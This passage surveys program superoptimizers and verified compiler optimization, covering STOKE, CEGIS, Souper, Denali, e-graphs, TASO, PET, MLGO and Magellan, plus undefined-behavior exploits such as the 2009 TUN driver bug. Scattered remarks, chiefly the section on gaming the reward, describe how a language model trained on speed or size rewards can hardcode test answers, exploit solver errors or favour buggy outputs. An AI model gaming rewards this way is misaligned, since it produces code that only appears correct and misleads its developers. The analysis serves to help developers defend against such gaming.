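The solver STOKE used could not handle formulas with two or more 64-bit multiplications or divisions, and the benchmarks had up to four. STOKE therefore treated these operations as uninterpreted functions, which means the solver assumed only that the same inputs always give the same result. It did not even assume that a × b equals b × a. If two programs agree whatever the function does, they also agree for actual multiplication or division, so this simplification could make the checker reject a correct rewrite but not accept a wrong one.

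It is also too weak to show that one wide multiplication gives the same result as four smaller ones and some additions, as in the Montgomery example. A later version of STOKE gives the solver a small set of axioms about multiplication and division, which must be true for the solver's proofs to be valid.

The second simplification concerns the stack, the area of memory where a function keeps its local variables. The checker assumes that code reaches the stack only at fixed distances from the stack pointer, the register that marks the stack's current end. It can then treat each location as a separate named variable and avoid many slow comparisons between addresses. The assumption suits unoptimized compiler output, which constantly stores and reloads variables this way. But if a program computed the address of a stack variable another way, the checker might not detect that two instructions touched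 the same location, and could accept a wrong rewrite.

The proofs also depend on a correct formula for every instruction, and one published result raises doubts about this. The benchmark SAXPY multiplies four 32-bit integers in an array by a constant and adds four others. gcc handled the integers one at a time, while STOKE found a seven-instruction version that handles all four together. In a comment under *Stochastic program optimization*, a reader pointed out that the printed code uses pmullw and paddw, which work on 16-bit numbers. With these instructions, 300 × 300 gives 24,464 instead of 90,000.

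Random 32-bit inputs should have exposed this almost immediately, and so should a proof. The listing may contain a misprint, the tests may have used small numbers, or the checker's formula for the instruction may have been wrong. Such formulas are easy to get wrong even when working from the manual, which can itself contain errors. The instruction reference *PMULLW* correctly gives a 16-bit description for the form that STOKE used, but wrongly describes a newer 128-bit form as multiplying 32-bit numbers.

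### Tests in place of proofs

In StanfordPL's tutorial for the released version, the proof is optional. The search uses eight tests, and STOKE then checks promising rewrites on 1,016 held-out tests. StanfordPL warns users that the result will be "optimal code that works on the testcases", so they have to choose the tests carefully.

The tutorial's bit-counting example shows why. The original program uses a loop to count the 1-bits in a 64-bit number. STOKE replaces the loop with popcntq, a single instruction that does the same, and the running time of the whole program falls from 1.046 to 0.133 seconds. But x86-64 also has popcntl, which counts only the lower 32 bits. If every test input fits in 32 bits, the two instructions return the same counts, and STOKE sometimes uses popcntl.

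The extra 1,016 tests protect against a program that happens to fit the eight search tests. They don't help here if they come from the same source and also contain only small numbers. StanfordPL suggests including some larger inputs, or using the formal checker and letting STOKE add any counterexample to the tests.

### Repeating the experiments at Delft

Nine years after the original paper, a bachelor's student at TU Delft tried to reproduce its results. Kowalewski (2022), in *Evaluating STOKE*, used the released program with the Stanford group's own configuration files, and timed the results on a laptop. For the three integer benchmarks without loops, the times in seconds were:

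| Benchmark | gcc -O3 | STOKE | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle through three values | 2.52 | 1.23 | 51% |
| Count 1-bits | 0.62 | 0.54 | 10 to 14% |
| SAXPY | 1.30 | 1.28 | -1 to 3% |

Kowalewski concluded that STOKE could match gcc on these benchmarks, although the gains were always smaller than the published ones. The printed code gives reason to doubt even the largest of these smaller gains.

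The first benchmark takes a number x and three values a, b and c. If x equals a, the answer is b, and if x equals c, the answer is a. Otherwise the answer is c. The rewrite that Schkufza and colleagues published does this with two comparisons (x is in edi, a in esi, b in edx and c in ecx):

```
cmp    ecx, edi    ; does x equal c?
cmove  ecx, esi    ; if so, the answer is a
xor    esi, edi    ; does x equal a?
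cmove  ecx, edx    ; if so, the answer is b
mov    rax, rcx    ; return the answer
```

The rewrite that Kowalewski obtained is one instruction shorter:

```
xor    rax, rax    ; rax = 0
xchg   eax, ecx    ; eax = c
xor    rdx, rdx    ; no effect on the answer
sar    rdx, 1      ; no effect on the answer
```

This code never reads x. It always returns c, and the last two instructions do nothing useful. If this is the program that Kowalewski timed, the 51% speedup came from skipping the required computation.

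Random tests would almost certainly miss the error. The chance that a random 32-bit x equals a or c is about one in two billion, so a set of 32 such tests would catch it about once in 67 million tries. Bansal and Aiken's solver had caught errors of this kind, and requiring a sound proof would have ruled out this rewrite too, since any input with x equal to a and b different from c is a counterexample.

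The bit-counting rewrite has a less serious problem, which mirrors the one in StanfordPL's tutorial. The function takes a 32-bit number, but the rewrite uses popcntq, which counts all 64 bits of the register. The usual x86-64 calling convention allows leftover data in the upper half, and the rewrite would count those bits too. It works as long as the calling code happens to clear them.

Kowalewski also tried STOKE on new programs and reported that only one became faster, a function that reads three elements of an array and combines them. The reported speedup was at least 6%, but the measurements are hard to interpret because STOKE's version is slower in the results table and the code labeled gcc -O3 looks like unoptimized output.

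The rewrite is also wrong for many arrays. It computes the right value, but its last instruction copies that value into the return register only if the lowest byte of the array's address has an odd number of 1-bits. The function returns the right answer if the address ends in hexadecimal 10, but returns one of the three index numbers if it ends in 30. Tests that always put the array at one address where the function works would not reveal this error, however many indices and array contents they covered.

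The only faulty rewrite that Kowalewski noticed was STOKE's version of a function with a loop, in a program for the traveling-salesman problem. It passed all of the generated tests and then crashed when the program ran. Kowalewski concluded that passing STOKE's tests does not guarantee a safe program. A crash stops a benchmark, but a function that returns the wrong number can run millions of times and record a good time unless the benchmark also compares its answers with the original's.

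## Souper: building optimizations from counterexamples

STOKE adds counterexamples to its tests but finds candidates by random edits. Souper, a superoptimizer for LLVM's IR, uses an SMT solver both to generate candidates and to check them. Each new candidate must give the correct result on every counterexample found so far. This method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

### Filling in the blanks

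The method comes from Sketch, a programming language that Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues described in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006). The programmer writes a simple version of a function and an incomplete fast version, with ?? in place of each constant that is hard to work out. For example, a programmer may remember that a fast way to isolate the rightmost 0-bit of x looks like ~(x + ??) & (x + ??), but forget the two constants. Here ~ flips every bit and & is a bitwise AND. Sketch fills in 0 and 1, which takes less than a second according to Solar-Lezama's *Program sketching* (2012).

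The constants have to work for every x, which is a hard thing to ask of a solver. Solvers are good at finding values that make a formula true, but that is a different request. University of Washington's *Theory*, a page of course notes, gives the example of asking a solver for numbers c and x such that c × x = x + x. The solver returns c = 0 and x = 0. This satisfies the equation, but the aim was to find c = 2, which works for every x. CEGIS covers every x by alternating between two simpler questions:

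1. Ask the solver for a program that gives the right answer on all the tests so far. If there is none, no program of the given form is correct.
2. Ask the solver for an input on which this program is wrong.
3. If such an input exists, add it to the tests and go back to step 1. If not, the program is correct.

Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, in *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, gave the method its name in 2008.

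### Three tests and a proof

Suppose the original computes x mod 8 for an unsigned 32-bit number x, and the rewrite should have the form x AND c. The loop has to find the constant c. It starts with the test x = 5, for which the right answer is 5:

| Tests so far | Constants that pass | Proposed c | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^30 | 5 | x = 2 (gives 0, should give 2) |
| 5, 2 | 2^29 | 15 | x = 8 (gives 8, should give 0) |
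| 5, 2, 8 | 2^28 | 7 | none |

The first proposal drops a needed bit, and the second keeps one bit too many. The third keeps only the lowest three bits, which are the remainder after division by 8, so the solver proves it correct.

The search used only three of the 2^32 possible inputs as tests, but those tests alone don't prove that 7 is right. They determine only the lowest four bits of c, so about 268 million constants pass all three. One of them is 23, which returns 16 instead of 0 for x = 16. If the solver had proposed 23, the proof would have failed and 16 could have become the fourth test.

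Each counterexample settles at least one more bit of c, so this loop needs at most 30. Some settle far more, such as the largest input, with all 32 bits set to 1, which would have left 7 as the only possible constant. The table happens to use the smallest counterexample each time. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) proves that always using the smallest one does not change which programs CEGIS can find, though it can change how many rounds the search takes.

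In the 2006 experiments, the number of counterexamples likewise depended on the number of unknown bits, and hardly on the number of possible inputs. For a checksum routine with a 32-bit input, Sketch needed 25 rounds to find 512 unknown bits and 511 rounds to find 8,192. In a later sketch of the AES encryption cipher, Sketch found more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each after trying 600 candidates.

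### Why counterexamples beat random tests

Random tests would also have worked well in the mod 8 example, because every wrong constant fails on at least half of all inputs. Ten random tests would rule out every constant except 7 about 97% of the time.

Counterexamples from a solver are much better than random tests at exposing rare errors. In the earlier case, the original checks whether a equals b + 1 and the rewrite always returns "no". Random tests almost never expose this error, but a solver can return a counterexample such as a = 1, b = 0 from a single query. That test then rejects every later candidate that always returns "no".

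The current candidate has also passed every test so far, so those tests miss any errors it has. More tests of the same kind will probably miss them too. Training a language model with a speed reward has the same problem if the tests never change. Developers could search for counterexamples to the model's latest programs and add them to the tests.

That search doesn't have to use a solver. Solar-Lezama notes that CEGIS also works with automated test generation, which can handle larger programs but may miss errors. The tests still improve, but the program may be wrong even when the generator finds no more errors.

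CEGIS works badly when each test rules out very little. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives the example of searching for a constant ?? such that x never equals y + ??. No such constant exists, but each pair of x and y rules out only one candidate, so the loop would have to eliminate the candidates one at a time.

Lookup tables cause the same problem. One Sketch benchmark adds two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table that starts empty. Each counterexample reveals one entry, so Sketch needed as many rounds as there were possible inputs. If a language model can see the tests and store their answers in its program, it can handle each new counterexample by adding its answer.

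### Letting the solver arrange the instructions

Sketch needs a programmer to write the outline of the fast version. *Synthesis of Loop-free Programs* (Gulwani, Jha and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool called Brahma that needs only a list of instructions. The unknowns in Brahma's formula are which line each instruction goes on and where each of its inputs comes from. For example, the list for turning off the rightmost 1-bit in x contains "subtract 1" and AND, which can form six different programs. The solver can put the subtraction on line 1 and the AND on line 2, with x and the result of line 1 as the AND's inputs, which gives the correct program, x & (x - 1).

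Brahma solved all 25 of its problems from *Hacker's Delight* in 2 to 14 rounds each, including the three kinds of problem on which STOKE's synthesis phase failed. For rounding up to the next power of two, it found a 12-line solution in nine rounds and under four minutes. CEGIS gives no partial credit, so its search isn't steered toward the program that always returns zero, as STOKE's was.

Brahma had an easier task than STOKE because its users chose the instructions and how many times each could appear, while STOKE chose from a large part of the x86-64 instruction set. Brahma still took 46 minutes to find its longest program, which had 16 lines. Gulwani and colleagues list the verification time for that program as 0.18 seconds, so almost all of the 46 minutes went into the search.

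### What Souper takes from a program

The first version of Souper, described in Regehr's *Early Superoptimizer Results*, only looks for expressions that are always true or always false. It found, for example, that -2 × x can never equal 1, which LLVM had not detected. The 2017 version constructs new instruction sequences using an extended form of Brahma's method.

For each instruction in LLVM's IR that produces an integer, Souper traces the value back through the instructions that computed it. It stops when it reaches a load from memory, a value from another function, or an instruction it has no model for, such as a floating-point operation. The result is a small pattern with no loops and one output. The pattern can include instructions from different parts of a function, as long as they contribute to the same value, whereas Bansal and Aiken's system collected adjacent instructions.

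Souper also records path conditions, which are facts that must be true because of the branches the program took to reach this point. For example, without more information, Souper can't simplify a check that a equals x and differs from y. But if the check runs only after a branch has established that x is less than y, then any a that equals x must differ from y, so Souper removes the second comparison. The path condition goes into the solver's formula, as x ≥ 0 did in the earlier shift example.

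Souper can also combine what it knows about branches that meet again. Sasnauskas and colleagues illustrate this with a function that branches on the remainder when an unsigned number a is divided by 4. If the remainder is 0, the function adds 3 to a. If it is 1, the function adds 2, and if it is 2, it adds 1. A remainder of 3 leaves a unchanged. The branches then meet, and the function returns the lowest two bits of a. Whichever branch the program took, a now leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so Souper can replace the whole computation with the constant 3.

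### Cheapest first

Souper runs CEGIS several times, raising the limit on the replacement's size each time. At first it allows no new instructions, so the replacement can only be a constant or one of the pattern's inputs. Then it allows one instruction, then two, and so on. At every size, it accepts only correct replacements. Like Massalin's search from shortest to longest, this finds a replacement with the fewest new instructions first.

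Regehr's *A Few Synthesizing Superoptimizer Results* describes an early version of Souper with a crude cost measure that counted most instructions as 1, constants as 0, and a division or a choice between two values as 3. To keep the search manageable, that version could use each basic operation only once, so it missed any replacement that needed two XORs.

Fewer instructions also didn't always mean better code. One replacement that the Souper team showed to LLVM's developers turned two instructions into one. But LLVM's convention is to use the two-instruction form, and its optimizer would have changed the code back.

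### A smaller, slower compiler

Sasnauskas and colleagues tested Souper by using it to compile LLVM itself. Souper found about 7,900 distinct optimizations and applied them 85,000 times. The resulting Clang was 4.4% smaller, at 64.3 MB instead of 67.2 MB. Much of the reduction seemed to come from proving that built-in error checks could never fail, so the compiler could leave them out.

However, the smaller Clang was about 2% slower at compiling C++ code. Souper had only replaced variables with constants, which should not slow a program down. The team did not know the cause but suspected an unlucky interaction with LLVM's other optimizations.

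The SPEC benchmarks showed a similar effect. Souper made five of the 12 programs faster and seven slower, and the overall score fell from 36.3 to 36.0. Total code size rose by about 2 KB. The team traced this to inlining, in which a compiler copies a function's code into the places that call it. Souper's changes had altered which functions LLVM inlined, and with inlining turned off, all 12 programs became smaller. A reward based on the estimated gain from each replacement would have counted all these changes as improvements, so a speed reward should also be based on measurements of the whole program.

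Souper was slow the first time it compiled a program, because it had to call the solver for each new pattern. Building LLVM and Clang took 88 minutes with Souper and 13 minutes without it. When the earlier results were cached, the build with Souper took 14 minutes.

The team also used Souper to suggest optimizations that developers could add to a compiler by hand. They extracted 15,846 distinct patterns of up to five instructions, without path conditions, from the Windows kernel. Souper found more efficient versions of 935 of them, with a time limit of one minute per pattern. For example, shifting an unsigned number right by three places gives zero only if the number is less than 8, so a single comparison can replace the shift and the test for zero.

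Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler already had rules for many of the 935 optimizations. The team chose 40 of the others that came up often, rewrote each as a general rule, proved it correct and added it to the compiler. The new rules made the kernel about 0.1% smaller.

### When the solver is wrong

Souper's guarantee depends on its SMT solver. Sasnauskas and colleagues once saw a program misbehave after Souper had optimized it, and traced the fault to a wrong answer from the solver, Z3. They reported the bug, and Z3's developers quickly fixed it.

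Running both programs on a counterexample shows whether it is real, but if a solver wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, there is no input to test. Some solvers can write out a proof that none exists, which a separate, simpler program can check. Sasnauskas and colleagues had not used such a solver, but they suggested doing so as a way to add Souper's optimizations to compilers that come with a proof of correctness.

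Even a rare solver error can affect a noticeable share of the results when a search keeps only successes. In the SPEC experiment, Souper examined about 126,000 distinct patterns and found 898 optimizations. If a faulty solver wrongly approved a replacement for one pattern in 10,000, about 13 results would be wrong. That would be roughly 1.4% of the accepted optimizations, 140 times the solver's error rate. Training a language model could make this worse, because the model would be rewarded for programs that trigger the error and learn to write more of them.

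To check Souper's results, the team read hundreds of optimizations by hand and posted results online for LLVM's developers to examine. They also compared results with Alive, the LLVM checking tool, which has its own formal description of LLVM's instructions and can catch mistakes in Souper's description. Catching a solver error may require a different solver. Souper writes its queries in a standard format that most solvers accept, so the team could compare solvers, but they did not do so routinely. They also ran the optimized programs' own test suites, which mainly turned up failures that they blamed on undefined behavior in those programs.

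### Minotaur, Hydra and later work

Google archived Souper's repository on October 30, 2025, which made it read-only. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists the last code change as August 2024. By then, researchers had built other tools to address some of Souper's main limitations.

*Minotaur* (Liu, Mada and Regehr, 2023) extended the approach to memory, floating-point numbers and vector instructions, which process several values at once. Minotaur tries different instructions and uses the solver to find their constants. It verifies each rewrite with Alive2, Alive's successor, and estimates speed with a model of the processor. One loop in the compression program gzip reversed 32 characters, compared each with a period and reversed the results. Minotaur removed both reversals, which reduced this part of the loop from 13 basic processor operations to three.

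On an Intel processor, Minotaur sped up the benchmarks for GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, by an average of 7.3%. It sped up the SPEC programs by an average of 1.5%.

For this work, Liu and colleagues had to write formal descriptions of 165 x86-specific operations. They tested each description on random inputs by comparing its results with those of the compiled code. This quickly exposed 14 bugs, 11 of which could produce wrong results. In one case, the description of an instruction that averages two numbers was wrong if the sum overflowed. With 8-bit numbers, for example, the average of 255 and 255 would come out as 127 if the sum kept only eight bits.

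A solver can't find such a mistake because it assumes the description is correct, so random testing is useful even when every rewrite comes with a proof. A comparison like this might have settled the doubts about STOKE's 16-bit instructions in the SAXPY benchmark.

Each of Souper's results also applied to only one pattern, with particular constants and a particular bit width. For example, Souper might find that shifting a 32-bit number right by three places and then left by three is the same as clearing its lowest three bits. A compiler developer would want a single rule covering every shift distance and width. *Hydra* (Mukherjee and Regehr, 2024) automated this generalization. Hydra could generalize 75% of the missed peephole optimizations that LLVM's developers had reported and nobody had yet generalized. Mukherjee and Regehr verified all of the resulting rules, and Hydra can turn them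 into C++ code for LLVM.

Work also continues on verifying the existing rules. LLVM's peephole optimizer, InstCombine, contains thousands of rules written in C++, which makes them hard to check automatically. *Toward A More Declarative InstCombine* (Bhat, Stefanesco and colleagues, 2026) proposes extracting them as plain before-and-after rules that a tool can verify. In one example, the width of the numbers is another unknown in the formula, so a single query can cover every width up to 64 bits.

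The approach has spread beyond LLVM. PyPy (2024), the project behind an alternative implementation of Python, used Z3 to look for simple rewrite rules for its compiler. Some newer systems use a language model to propose candidates and a solver to check them.

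## Optimizers that may apply only proven-safe transformations

Souper needs a proof for every replacement it finds. An optimizer doesn't need these separate proofs if it applies only transformations that never change what a program computes. Each transformation still needs a proof that it is safe, but only once.

### Denali's axioms

Denali, a superoptimizer that Joshi and colleagues presented in 2001, applies only proven-safe transformations. Its users supply code but no tests. Denali comes with about 700 lines of axioms, including equalities such as 2 × x = x << 1, where << shifts the bits of a number to the left. From these, it works out many ways of computing the same result, and a SAT solver then picks the fastest.

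Suppose the code computes r × 4 + 1 on Compaq's Alpha processor, where r is a register. Three axioms matter here:

- 4 = 2^2
- k × 2^n = k << n
- k × 4 + n = s4addl(k, n), an Alpha instruction that multiplies by four and adds

The first axiom is useful even though the Alpha has no instruction for powers, because it lets Denali apply the second, which replaces the multiplication with a faster shift. The third improves on this by reducing the whole computation to one instruction.

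An optimizer that overwrites the code at each step might replace a multiplication by four with a shift and then miss s4addl, because the multiplication is gone. Compiler developers call this the phase-ordering problem. Denali avoids it by keeping the old version alongside the new one.

The solver checks whether the processor can finish within a given number of cycles. Its unknowns include which instructions start in which cycle, and one constraint is that an instruction's inputs must be ready before it starts. Denali tries different limits until it finds the smallest one that works. It took about 25 seconds to find the optimal five-cycle program for reversing the four bytes of a number.

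The time a memory access takes depends on whether the data is already in the processor's cache, so programmers have to give Denali an estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the processor waits for the data and the code runs more slowly, but the result is still correct. A faulty cost model can't make Denali choose a wrong program, as it can with STOKE's weighted sum.

### How an e-graph keeps every version

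Denali stores the different versions in an e-graph. Each node of an e-graph is a constant, a variable or an operation, and nodes with the same value belong to the same class. Each input to an operation is a class, so any node in that class can serve as the input.

Equality saturation is an optimization method based on this structure. It applies every rule wherever it fits until nothing new appears or time runs out, and then extracts the cheapest version according to a cost model. Willsey, Nandi and colleagues (2020), in *egg*, describe a widely applicable library for it and illustrate the method with the expression (a × 2) / 2. The e-graph starts with four classes, for a, 2, a × 2 and the whole expression:

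| Rule | Effect on the e-graph |
|---|---|
| x × 2 = x << 1 | adds a << 1 to the class of a × 2 |
| (x × y) / z = x × (y / z) | adds a × (2 / 2) to the class of the whole expression |
| x / x = 1 | puts 2 / 2 in the same class as 1 |
| x × 1 = x | merges the class of the whole expression with the class of a |

The member of the final class that takes the least computation is a, so the optimizer can remove both operations. An optimizer that replaced a × 2 with a << 1 in the first step would have no 2 / 2 left to cancel.

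An e-graph can hold a huge number of versions in little space. For example, a sum of ten numbers can be grouped in about 34 million ways, not counting swaps of the two sides of an addition, and an e-graph can represent them all with about 28,500 additions. But the number of additions in the e-graph roughly triples with each further term, so a large program can still exhaust the available time or memory.

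When two classes merge, operations that use them may become equal too, and the e-graph has to merge those. egg does this once per round of rules instead of after every merge. On Willsey and colleagues' 32 tests, this change made equality saturation 21 times as fast. Eight of the tests reached the 100-round limit before the rules stopped producing new equalities.

### A rule that fails on half of all inputs

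The equality (a × 2) / 2 = a holds for mathematical integers but can fail for signed 32-bit integers that wrap around on overflow. If a is 2^30, doubling it gives 2^31, which wraps to -2^31, and halving that gives -2^30. The equality fails whenever the doubling overflows, which happens for half of all 32-bit inputs.

The faulty step in the table is the second rule, which moves the division inside the multiplication. When division discards the remainder, that rule is wrong even without overflow. For example, (3 × 1) / 2 is 1, but 3 × (1 / 2) is 0.

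Whether a rule is safe also depends on the language. In C, a compiler may replace `(a * 2) / 2` with `a` if `a` is signed, because signed overflow is undefined behavior, but not if `a` is unsigned, because unsigned arithmetic must wrap on overflow.

Equality saturation thus requires proof of the rules rather than of each optimized program, and a single false rule can do a lot of damage. Suppose the rules include x / x = 1 and 0 / x = 0, and the e-graph contains the expression 0 / 0. The two rules put 0 and 1 in the same class, so for every x, x = x × 1 = x × 0 = 0. The optimizer will then replace the whole program with the constant 0, because that version requires the least computation.

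egg lets developers attach conditions to rules to prevent this. It can record facts about each class, such as a known constant value or sign, and apply x / x = 1 only where x can't be zero. Developers still have to write the right condition, so it makes sense to verify each rule with a tool like Alive before using it.

### TASO: generating the rules

Writing rules by hand is slow as well as risky. In 2019, TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, had about 53,000 lines of code implementing 155 rules for optimizing neural networks. *TASO* (Jia, Padon and colleagues, 2019) generated such rules automatically.

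TASO represents a neural network as a graph of operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. It enumerates all graphs of up to four operations, runs them on random inputs and looks for pairs that give the same results, much as Bansal and Aiken's system did for machine code. This produced 28,744 candidate rules. TASO then removed the rules that a more general rule already covered, which left 743.

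TASO then proved all 743 rules from 43 basic properties of the operations, such as the fact that matrix multiplication is associative. Unlike Bansal and Aiken, Jia and colleagues never saw a wrong rule pass the random tests. They attribute this to neural networks' heavy arithmetic and lack of branches, which leave few rare special cases.

The proofs assume that the 43 properties, which people wrote, are true. When TASO couldn't prove a rule that looked correct, the team added a property that made the proof possible. This could easily have introduced a false assumption, so they checked every property against simple implementations of the operations, for all tensor sizes up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, and found several bugs.

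One false property would be that convolution, the main operation in image-recognition networks, is always linear. It isn't linear when it includes a ReLU step, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying ReLU to the sum -1 + 1 gives 0, but applying it to each number before adding gives 1.

A correct rule can also produce an invalid program. One of TASO's rules combines two matrix multiplications that share an input into one larger multiplication. If the second multiplication uses the result of the first, the combined operation would need its own output as an input. TASO therefore checks for such cycles every time it applies a rule.

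To estimate speed, TASO times each operation once on the hardware and adds up the times. On ResNet-50, a network that developers had already optimized heavily, it only matched existing frameworks. On four newer networks, its versions ran 1.3 to 2.8 times as fast with NVIDIA's standard operation library. (Mirage, the subject of *A Multi-Level Superoptimizer for Tensor Programs* (2024), extends the search into the GPU kernels themselves.)

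### PET: repairing a rewrite that is partly wrong

*PET* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) describes an optimizer that also allows transformations that get part of the output wrong, as long as it can repair that part.

For example, a GPU can process one wide image more efficiently than two narrow ones, so PET may join two images side by side before a convolution. Each output pixel depends on neighboring input pixels, so the output pixels along the seam are incorrect. PET recomputes those pixels with the original method and keeps the rest.

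To do this, PET has to identify exactly which pixels are wrong in an output that can have millions of values. It groups the output positions whose formulas sum over the same range. In a convolution where each pixel depends on the 3 × 3 block around it, there are nine such groups: the interior, the four edges and the four corners. Wang and colleagues proved that if two programs agree at one position in a group and at its neighbor in each dimension, they agree in the whole group. A convolution's output has four dimensions, so checking five positions per group is enough.

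At each of these positions, PET compares the programs on random inputs. It uses integers modulo the prime p = 2^31 - 1, which avoids rounding and overflow. If the programs differ at a position, the probability that they agree there on one random input is at most n / p, where n is the number of input tensors. For a convolution with two inputs, an image and a set of weights, this probability is less than one in a billion. A second independent test reduces it to less than one in 10^18.

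Random tests give no such guarantee for ordinary code, which may contain a comparison that is true for just one input in four billion. PET can rely on the theorem because it applies it only to operations that are linear in each input, such as matrix multiplication and convolution. A program built from these operations can't contain such a comparison.

Networks optimized by PET ran up to 2.5 times as fast as they did under the best existing framework, although one network showed no gain at one of the settings tested. Repairs can cancel these gains, because recomputing a small region may take about as long as the full operation. PET therefore merges repairs and data rearrangements into neighboring operations. Without this merging, PET's version of CSRNet, an image-analysis network, ran 2.9 times slower and was slower than the original.

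### Learning which safe transformations to use

A compiler contains many transformations that its developers consider safe. Machine learning can improve decisions about when to use them without changing the transformations themselves.

*MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning to train a model that decides which function calls LLVM should inline. The model takes 11 numbers describing the call and its surroundings, and outputs yes or no. LLVM handles the correctness requirements and carries out the inlining, so even a badly trained model can't directly make the program incorrect.

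The reward is the reduction in code size. If inlining makes the calling function 30 bytes longer but lets the compiler delete a 100-byte function, the reward is 70. If other code still needs that function, the reward is -30. The compiler doesn't know these sizes when it decides whether to inline, so training used the total size of the finished code instead. Trofin and colleagues chose size over speed because size is easy to measure and has no noise. After about 12 hours of training, the model made a large Google search application 4.95% smaller than LLVM's own size-optimizing rules did. A larger model trained for about 150 hours with a different method reached a 5.94% reduction.

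In *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote the decision rule as C++ code, and an evolutionary search selected and improved the best versions. Magellan's inlining rule has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's. It reduced the size of more than ten of Google's production programs by 8.79% on average, slightly more than the 8.52% from the neural network Google was using.

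Improving speed was much harder. Magellan's first search started from a rule that never inlined anything and stalled at one that made the Clang compiler 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule did. A newer language model also failed to beat LLVM from the same start, but it beat LLVM by 0.61% when it continued from the first search's best rule.

Chen and colleagues write that the compiler's output is always correct, because LLVM checks whether inlining is legal before it runs the rule. This assumes that the rule's generated C++ code only reads the program. But the function that Magellan writes receives a reference to the call, and LLVM's programming interface allows it to modify the program through that reference. A neural network that can only output yes or no cannot do this. Developers who let a language model write the rule should therefore restrict what its code can do, or check the compiled programs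 as well.

Other systems choose passes, the optimization steps that a compiler runs one after another. *The Next 700 ML-Enabled Compiler Optimizations* (2023) connected LLVM to models that choose the order of passes, split loops and assign values to registers. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, calls a language model in this role a selector. In *ECCO* (2026), the language model proposes general goals and a genetic algorithm works out the exact order of passes. *AutoPass* (2026) revises its choices after timing the compiled program.

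### Gaming the reward with legal moves

Even if every available action preserves the program's meaning, a model can raise its reward without making the code faster. *Compiler-R1* (2025) trains a language model to choose compiler passes and bases the reward on the share of IR instructions those passes remove, but code with fewer instructions can be slower.

Suppose a loop has two instructions that do the work and three that keep count and jump back, and it runs 1,000 times. The processor executes 5,000 instructions. If the compiler unrolls the loop so that each pass does the work of four, the loop has 11 instructions and runs 250 times, for a total of 2,750. That is 45% fewer instructions executed, but the code is longer, so the reward goes down, and a model trained this way can learn to avoid unrolling.

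Measuring only part of the result causes similar problems. MLGO computed its reward from separately compiled files, whereas Magellan used the size of the final program after linking. A model can also make something worse that the reward doesn't measure. Trofin and colleagues set a hard limit on how much inlining could enlarge the code, because a misbehaving model could produce correct code that took later passes longer and longer to process.

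A benchmark may also not separate good decisions from arbitrary ones. Chen and colleagues used Magellan to set the order in which LLVM assigns values to registers. The rule it produced gave every value the same priority and came within 0.15% of LLVM's elaborate rules on a large search workload. This rule may be enough for that workload, but the result is weak evidence that it would do as well on other programs.

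Testing the compiled program is still worthwhile because compilers' own rules can contain bugs. A search over unusual pass orders may trigger one, and if the resulting program wrongly skips some work, a speed reward will favor that order.

### Programs that the rules don't reach

Schkufza and colleagues objected that Denali and equality saturation can only be as good as the rules that experts give them. They doubted that an expert would have thought to write the equality behind STOKE's Montgomery routine, which replaces four multiplications with one. They conceded that these methods can handle some loops, which STOKE at the time could not.

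Equality saturation avoids STOKE's difficulty with reaching programs through slower ones. An e-graph keeps the original program when it adds a slower intermediate version, so the slower version only takes up space. Denali's rewrite of 4 as 2^2 is a small example. But equality saturation still can't get from one program to another if no chain of rules connects them.

TASO's automatic rule generation partly answers the objection about experts. One of its rules turns two averaging operations and an addition into a single convolution, which no existing framework did at the time. But TASO generated rules with at most four operations on each side, and any larger change has to be a chain of these rules.

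*Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026) describes a guiding agent that can either apply the compiler's own rewrites or ask a language model to write new code. The language model can make changes that no compiler rule covers, but its rewrites aren't guaranteed to be correct, so each one has to be checked.

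## C and C++ compilers that exploit undefined behavior

C and C++ compilers sometimes break a program that seems to work when they optimize it, even though they follow the language standard exactly. This happens because many such programs have undefined behavior on some inputs, and the standard allows any result for those inputs.

C and C++ leave some behavior undefined partly for historical reasons. As Popescu and Lopes (2025) explain in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*, C's designers wanted an operation such as addition to need only one instruction on any processor. Processors handled signed overflow differently, so the standard left it undefined. Modern processors all wrap around to the other end of the range, but they still differ on other operations, such as shifting a 32-bit 1 left by 32 places, which gives 0 on ARM and 1 on x86. Other errors, such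 as reading past the end of an array, are undefined because checking for them would take time.

Compiler developers later realized that they could also use undefined behavior to simplify programs. Signed overflow is undefined, so a compiler can assume it never happens and replace `x + 1 > x` with `true`, or `a + b > a` with `b > 0`. But programmers often write such comparisons to detect overflow. The test `if (x + 100 < x)` is meant to catch an `x` so large that the sum wraps around to a negative number. A compiler that assumes no overflow treats the condition as always false and deletes the test, along with the error handling that depends on it.

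### The null check in Linux's TUN driver

In 2009, a deletion of this kind let attackers take over Linux machines. The faulty code was in the TUN driver, which provides virtual network devices:

```
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;   // read a field of the object tun points to
if (!tun)                    // if tun is null (points to nothing),
    return POLLERR;          // return an error
```

The second line checks whether the pointer tun is null, but this is too late because the first line has already dereferenced it. Dereferencing a null pointer is undefined behavior, so GCC, the GNU C compiler, inferred that tun could not be null and removed the check.

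GCC's manual, which Red Hat (2009) quoted in a bug report, justifies this by assuming that using a null pointer "would have halted the program". That is usually true, because a null pointer refers to address zero, where programs normally have no memory. But an attacker on the same machine could place memory there. The first line then read the attacker's data instead of crashing, and with the check gone, the driver went on to use it. According to *CVE-2009-1897 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, this let local users gain privileges on kernel versions 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1.

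Zdrnja (2009), in *A new fascinating Linux kernel vulnerability*, at first blamed the compiler for adding a flaw to correct source code. Brad Spengler, who wrote the exploit, then pointed out that the source code was already wrong and would crash whenever the pointer `tun` was null. The compiler had turned that crash into a way to take over the machine. Developers had already fixed the bug without realizing it was a security problem.

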